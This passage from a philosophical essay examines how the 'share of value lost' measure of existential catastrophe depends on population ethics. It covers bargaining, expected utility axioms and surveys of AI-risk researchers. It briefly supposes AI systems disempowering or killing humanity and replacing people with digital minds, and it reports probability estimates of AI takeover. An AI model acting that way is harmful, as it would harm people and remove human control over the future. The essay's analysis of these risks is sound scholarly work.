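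But majority voting can produce inconsistent choices. Suppose three views have equal credence and rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord point out that a parliament that decides each issue separately can also make a series of choices that is worse on every view than another series it could have chosen. Delegates could avoid this by bargaining over all of a person's future decisions at once, but nobody could work out what they would agree on.

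A formal model makes the bargaining precise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, choose the option that maximises the product of each view's gain over a fallback, with each gain raised to the power of the credence in that view. If the fallback gives each view its worst available result, and λ is the chance of choosing X, the product for our example is proportional to

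$$\lambda^{0.1} \times (1 - \lambda)^{0.9}$$

The product of the views' gains is highest when λ is 0.1, which gives a lottery with a 10% chance of X and a 90% chance of Y. The scale of each view's gains only multiplies the product by a constant, so the 10^20 units at stake on the total view don't affect the solution. Under this lottery, the chance of extinction is 4%, of disempowerment 45% and of vast flourishing 51%.

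Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of weighing value by credence. One difficulty is that moral views don't negotiate, so nothing determines what happens if they fail to agree. If the fallback were Y, for example, any chance of X would be worse according to the view that counts only existing people, so bargaining would select Y for certain.

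## Whether the measure presupposes the total view

Averaging the share of value lost across several moral views only makes sense if that share can be calculated under each view. Someone might suspect that it can be calculated only under the total view. That suspicion could mean that the measure's definition assumes the total view, that its formal requirements exclude rival views, or that the people who use it assume the total view without saying so. One of these claims could be true and the others false.

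### The definition and the gap it divides by

The formula requires a value for each future, but any population axiology can supply it. For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, "value" is whatever we care about, and it plays the same role as "desirable future development" in Bostrom's definition. Under the same formula, disempowerment without death lost 64% of value on the average view and 56% when only existing people count, so the total view can't be part of the definition.

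But the formula does divide by the gap in value between extinction and the best future, and some views give more reason than others to expect such a gap. Greaves observes that the total view quite naturally implies that premature extinction would be enormously bad, while it is less clear what person-affecting views imply. Views that give strong priority to reducing suffering are also less likely to count extinction as bad. Still, she doesn't tie the badness of extinction to the total view alone. Some philosophers think extinction would be terrible for reasons unrelated to welfare, and a total utilitarian could welcome it if humans do enough harm to other animals.

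The size of the gap can also depend on how humanity ends. Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition of extinction does not specify how well the last people live. Suppose, as a variant, that the zero point is an extinction in which the people alive today choose not to have children. The table shows the loss from disempowerment without death for different levels of welfare in that last generation.

| Welfare of the last generation | Loss, counting existing people only | Loss on the total view |
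|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 100% | almost 100% |
| 9 | 500% | almost 100% |
| 9.9 | 5,000% | almost 100% |
| 10 | undefined | almost 100% |
| 11 | −500% | almost 100% |

On the total view, the gap is about 10^21 units in every row. If only existing people count, it shrinks from nine units per person to zero, while disempowerment still leaves each person five units worse off than vast flourishing would. The share of value lost to disempowerment therefore grows without limit as the last generation's welfare approaches 10, where the formula divides by zero. That generation's welfare might even reach 11, because people without descendants could spend everything on themselves. The gap would then be negative, and disempowerment would score better than vast flourishing even though everyone who counts would be half as well off.

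A presentist can avoid this by fixing the zero at an extinction that kills everyone early, as in the five futures. A childless last generation with a welfare of 9 would then lose 11%. Greaves recommends something similar for her definition, which counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it is roughly as bad as extinction. She says that if extinction isn't very bad, the definition needs a different benchmark, and the right one depends on why it isn't.

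Greaves's example concerns animals. If humanity's survival would add 100 units of value through human lives and subtract 120 through harm to animals, extinction would be 20 units better than survival. She suggests using only the 100 units of human value as the benchmark. A dictatorship that cut those units to 10 without helping the animals would destroy 90% of the benchmark, so it would count as a catastrophe even though extinction wouldn't.

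The definition is neutral about what has value, but using extinction as the zero point works best for views on which extinction is a huge loss no matter how it happens.

### What the formal requirements exclude

Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that their scale works only for views that meet the four requirements of expected utility theory. For each requirement, the table lists a population view that fails it.

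| Requirement | What it demands | A population view that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | Critical-range views |
| Transitivity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C | Thomas's wide, hard version of the asymmetry |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Views on which excellent lives always take priority over lesser ones |
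| Independence | Mixing the same third prospect, in the same proportion, into both sides of a comparison doesn't reverse it | The average view, if it divides expected total welfare by expected population |

Critical-range views fail completeness because they leave some futures incomparable. Mogensen mentions an extreme case in *Moral demands and the far future*, a view on which populations of different sizes are never comparable. Of the five futures, only vast flourishing and digital replacement have equally many people, so this view ranks one pair out of ten and can't compare any future with extinction. Mogensen doubts that the view is even minimally plausible. The view implies that a population of blissful lives is no better than a population of lives containing only suffering, unless the two are the same size.

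The asymmetry can lead to nearly the same result. Mogensen notes that it follows from a critical range that starts at zero and has no upper limit. Among the five futures, one with a larger population always ranks higher at a critical level of zero and lower at a high enough level, so again only vast flourishing and digital replacement are comparable. Unlike the view about population sizes, the asymmetry still ranks extinction above digital replacement if the digital minds have a welfare of −2.

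The simple formula used earlier for the asymmetry is complete because it gives every added good life a value of exactly zero. As a result, it can't rank adding people with excellent lives above adding the same number with barely good ones. Thomas's wide, hard view can, but it violates transitivity. In a variant of digital replacement, the AI systems kill people slightly sooner, so that existing people have a welfare of 0.9, and then create 10^11 minds with a welfare of 10.

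On Thomas's view, we ought to choose extinction over this variant, because existing people do slightly better under extinction and the happy minds don't count in the variant's favour. We ought to choose the variant over disempowerment without death, which has equally many later lives, because each of those lives is five units better in the variant. The total gain is 5 × 10^11 units, compared with a loss to existing people of 4.1 × 10^10. But we also ought to choose disempowerment without death over extinction, because each existing person gains four units. These three choices form a cycle, which no assignment of numbers to the options can represent.

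Continuity rules out absolute priorities. For example, a view might first compare the expected number of lives with a welfare of at least 10 and consider total welfare only to break ties. Digital replacement contains no such lives, so this view prefers any gamble between the small civilization and extinction to guaranteed digital replacement, as long as the civilization has some chance. The value of digital replacement must then be higher than extinction's value of zero but lower than every positive number. If we round it down to zero, digital replacement, disempowerment and extinction all lose 100%, although the view ranks them in that order from best to worst.

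The total view can fail here too. If some feasible future contains infinitely many good lives, any chance of it is better than any guaranteed finite future.

The average view satisfies independence if we rank gambles by their expected average, but not if we divide expected total welfare by expected population. Under the second method, a guaranteed small civilization scores 11.98 and guaranteed vast flourishing scores 10. If we mix a 99% chance of extinction into both, the small civilization's score falls to about 6.5, because the people in the extinction branch make up half of the expected population. Vast flourishing still scores 10 and now ranks higher, because the same people are a negligible part of its expected population.

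The total, critical-level and average views and presentism can all meet the four requirements, so the requirements don't single out the total view. But they make it hard to represent person-affecting views fairly. Presentism is a person-affecting view that can meet them, but it ignores the suffering of people who don't exist yet. More careful versions tend to give up completeness or transitivity, so the share of value lost is often undefined for them. A table that includes "the person-affecting view" will therefore usually show a cruder version.

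### What people seem to assume

Bensinger used the idea in a survey, reported in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021). He asked about 117 people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". One question asked about this happening because humanity did too little technical safety research, and the other because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. Forty-four people replied. The mean answer to the first question was about 30% and the median was 20%. For the second, the mean was about 40% and the median was 30%.

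Bensinger explained in detail what he meant by technical safety research, but the questions didn't specify a population view or a threshold for "drastically". One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, found the wording confusing because it could describe a future far better than the present that might have been drastically better still, or a destroyed world. The respondent would have given a higher number for the first reading and a lower one for the second, and tried to pick a number in between. Another respondent counted a world where AI systems had shaped people's preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfied them as fitting the description, but guessed that this wasn't quite a central example.

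In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post, a reader asked whether "drastically less" was meant relatively or absolutely. Bensinger replied that he meant a large relative change, so losing one galaxy would not be an existential catastrophe, but losing 10% of all reachable galaxies clearly would. The 10% claim assumes that value grows roughly in proportion to resources, as it does on the total view and on critical-level views. On the average view, or if only existing people count, losing a tenth of the galaxies might not reduce value at all.

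The reader suggested stating a percentage, or asking what fraction of the future's value would be lost in expectation. Bensinger agreed that a number would have helped, but said the exact threshold hardly matters if failure almost always destroys at least 98% of the value. Whether it does depends partly on the population view, since disempowerment without death destroys more than 98% of the value on the total view but far less on the average view.

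A researcher might assign a probability of 10% to extinction, 20% to disempowerment without death, 40% to the small civilization and 30% to vast flourishing. Setting aside what causes each outcome, this researcher could give any of the following answers, depending on the unstated view.

| Question | Total or critical-level (α = 3) | Average | Existing people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing over 90% | 70% | 10% | 10% |
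| Chance of losing over 50% | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of losing over 10% | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Expected share lost | 70% | 28% | 21% |

The forecast is the same in every cell. Asking for the expected fraction removes the threshold problem, but the answer still ranges from 21% to 70%. Individual answers to the survey ran from about 2% to 98%, and some of that spread could reflect different values rather than different expectations about AI. Nobody can tell how much, because Bensinger didn't ask about values. His own reading relied on scale, but that isn't evidence that his respondents shared that reading.

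For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had put a similar question to 135 researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies. They used Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe and explicitly included cases where humanity survives but falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. The mean estimate was 23% and the median 10%. One of the organisers later suggested that some respondents might have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction despite the definition, and that Bensinger's phrase makes the outcome sound more likely.

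Later surveys used different questions. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers divided their probability among five outcomes. The average probabilities were 24% for extremely good, 26% for good on balance, 18% for neutral, 17% for bad on balance and 14% for extremely bad. Respondents didn't have to compare the future with the best attainable one, so many would probably call the small civilization extremely good, although on the total view it loses nearly all value. In the larger survey behind Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the median probability for extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction was about 5%, according to the forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*.

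In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% to human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. That wording does not mention value, but it combines two outcomes that rank very differently under population views. One attendee put extinction below 10% and thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

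Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay provides some further evidence of a tilt towards scale. They introduce population ethics by listing the total, critical-level and variable-value views, but no person-affecting view. Although they present these only as examples, someone who learned about the measure from their essay could easily conclude that the only question is how much additional people matter, not whether they do.

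### Large stakes without an agreed ranking

All this would matter less if every plausible view implied that an astronomical amount of value depends on how our actions affect the long-run future. Mogensen argues that many do, including the total view, the average view and the asymmetry. He expects critical-level and variable-value views to agree, since under suitable conditions they behave like the total or average view.

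For the total view, he uses Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives. Reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth as much as saving 100 million lives.

His example for the average view does not involve extinction. A trillion people will live across all of history, each with a welfare of 10, except that 1,000 of the first 100 billion will fall ill and have a welfare of 0. You can cure them, which adds 10,000 units of welfare. Or you can try something with a small chance of making everyone born later 1% better off, which would add 9 × 10^10 units. The population is the same either way, so the average view favours the second option if its chance of success is above about 1 in 9 million.

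For the asymmetry, Mogensen looks at lives that are not worth living. Infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which kills children after great suffering, affects about 1 in 320,000 newborns in the United States. At that rate, 10^16 future people would include more than 30 billion cases. Preventing a third of them would spare more than 10 billion children. The argument requires each additional life of suffering to be as bad as the last, however many there are. Parfit also thought this was true.

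Mogensen recognises that the views can still imply different choices. The total view gives more weight to preventing extinction than the average view does, and the asymmetry gives priority to preventing future suffering. A variant of the five futures shows how far these choices can differ. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of vast flourishing, where one later life in 100 million has a welfare of −10. The table gives the expected gain from four policies. Its columns use different units, so gains can be compared only within a column.

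| Policy | Total | Average | Asymmetry (simple formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the risk of extinction to 9% | 10^19 | 0.09 | −10^11 |
| Replace vast flourishing with the small civilization | −9 × 10^20 | 1.8 | 9 × 10^12 |
| Prevent every bad life | 9 × 10^12 | 0.0000002 | 9 × 10^12 |
| Give everyone alive today one more unit of welfare | 10^10 | 0.1 | 10^10 |

(The small civilization in the second row has the same proportion of bad lives as vast flourishing.)

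On the total view, cutting extinction risk is the best of the four policies and settling for a small civilization is a disaster. On the average view, settling for a small civilization is best. On the asymmetry, cutting extinction risk makes things worse, because survival brings 10^12 lives of suffering. People who hold these three views could all agree that the long-run future matters enormously and still try to stop each other's work.

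The last row also limits Mogensen's claim about the average view. Helping people alive today is worth slightly more than cutting the extinction risk by a percentage point, because if humanity goes extinct, those people are the whole population being averaged. This doesn't happen in Mogensen's example, because his trillion people exist in every outcome. If we include 100 billion past people with a welfare of 1, the gain from helping people alive today falls to 0.009, and cutting the risk is worth ten times as much. A larger background population would widen the difference, but the average view doesn't make the future important as automatically as his example suggests.

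Mogensen notes in a footnote that the asymmetry may share the greedy neutrality of critical-range views. If so, a policy that prevented a billion miserable lives but also changed how many happy people were born might not be better overall. He doubts that this affects his concrete cases, and thinks that, if it did, it would count against the asymmetry more than against his conclusion about the stakes. That seems right, but the possibility is another reason not to infer a ranking of policies from the size of the stakes.

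### Naming the view or splitting the number

The easiest remedy is to name the population view whenever one reports a share of value lost. "A 99.99% loss on the total view" is much more informative than "a 99.99% loss". The name alone isn't always enough, though. If value levels off as total welfare grows, the loss from disempowerment without death can be anything from 0.5% to almost 100%, depending on how soon value levels off. A report that uses a critical-level view also needs to state the critical level, and every report needs to state which future counts as the best.

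A writer could also report a separate share for each of several views. This shows how much the grade depends on the view, and it would have exposed the ambiguity in the 2021 survey. But it leaves out views that don't yield a number, and readers may be tempted to average the shares, which requires deciding how to scale the views against one another.

Separate estimates for deaths, loss of control and long-run value avoid some of these difficulties. In 2023 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published such estimates because people kept asking him for the probability of a really bad outcome, and he thought the question had several answers. The deadlines in the table are counted from the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

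| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years | 46% |

The outcomes overlap. The 20% for mass death consists of 11 percentage points from takeovers and nine from other causes, such as more destructive wars. The 46% combines the 22% for takeover, those nine points and another 15 for mistakes such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. Christiano warned readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might give 33% one day and 66% another.

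Even rough numbers like these let people with different values estimate their own expected loss, which they could not do from a single P(doom). Someone who counts only existing people could treat the 20% as extinction, and the 11 points of takeover in which most people survive as disempowerment without death. If the remaining mistakes do not harm people alive today, the expected loss is about 26%. A totalist who regards everything in the 46% as a near-total loss gets 46%.

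The third estimate still depends on an unstated view about what would have made the future good, since that determines whether humanity has messed it up. Christiano said that a takeover might not lead to an objectively terrible future. A totalist would want to know how many minds the AI systems create and how well those minds live.

"Most humans die" also covers cases that the total view treats very differently. If a disaster killed half of the people alive today and the survivors went on to flourish on a vast scale, someone who counts only existing people would record a loss of 50%, while a totalist would record practically none. When a reader asked, Christiano acknowledged that he had treated the chance of most people dying from causes other than takeover as roughly equal to the chance of extinction. Reporting the two probabilities separately would take one more line, and on the total view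 almost all of the value depends on the difference between the two outcomes.
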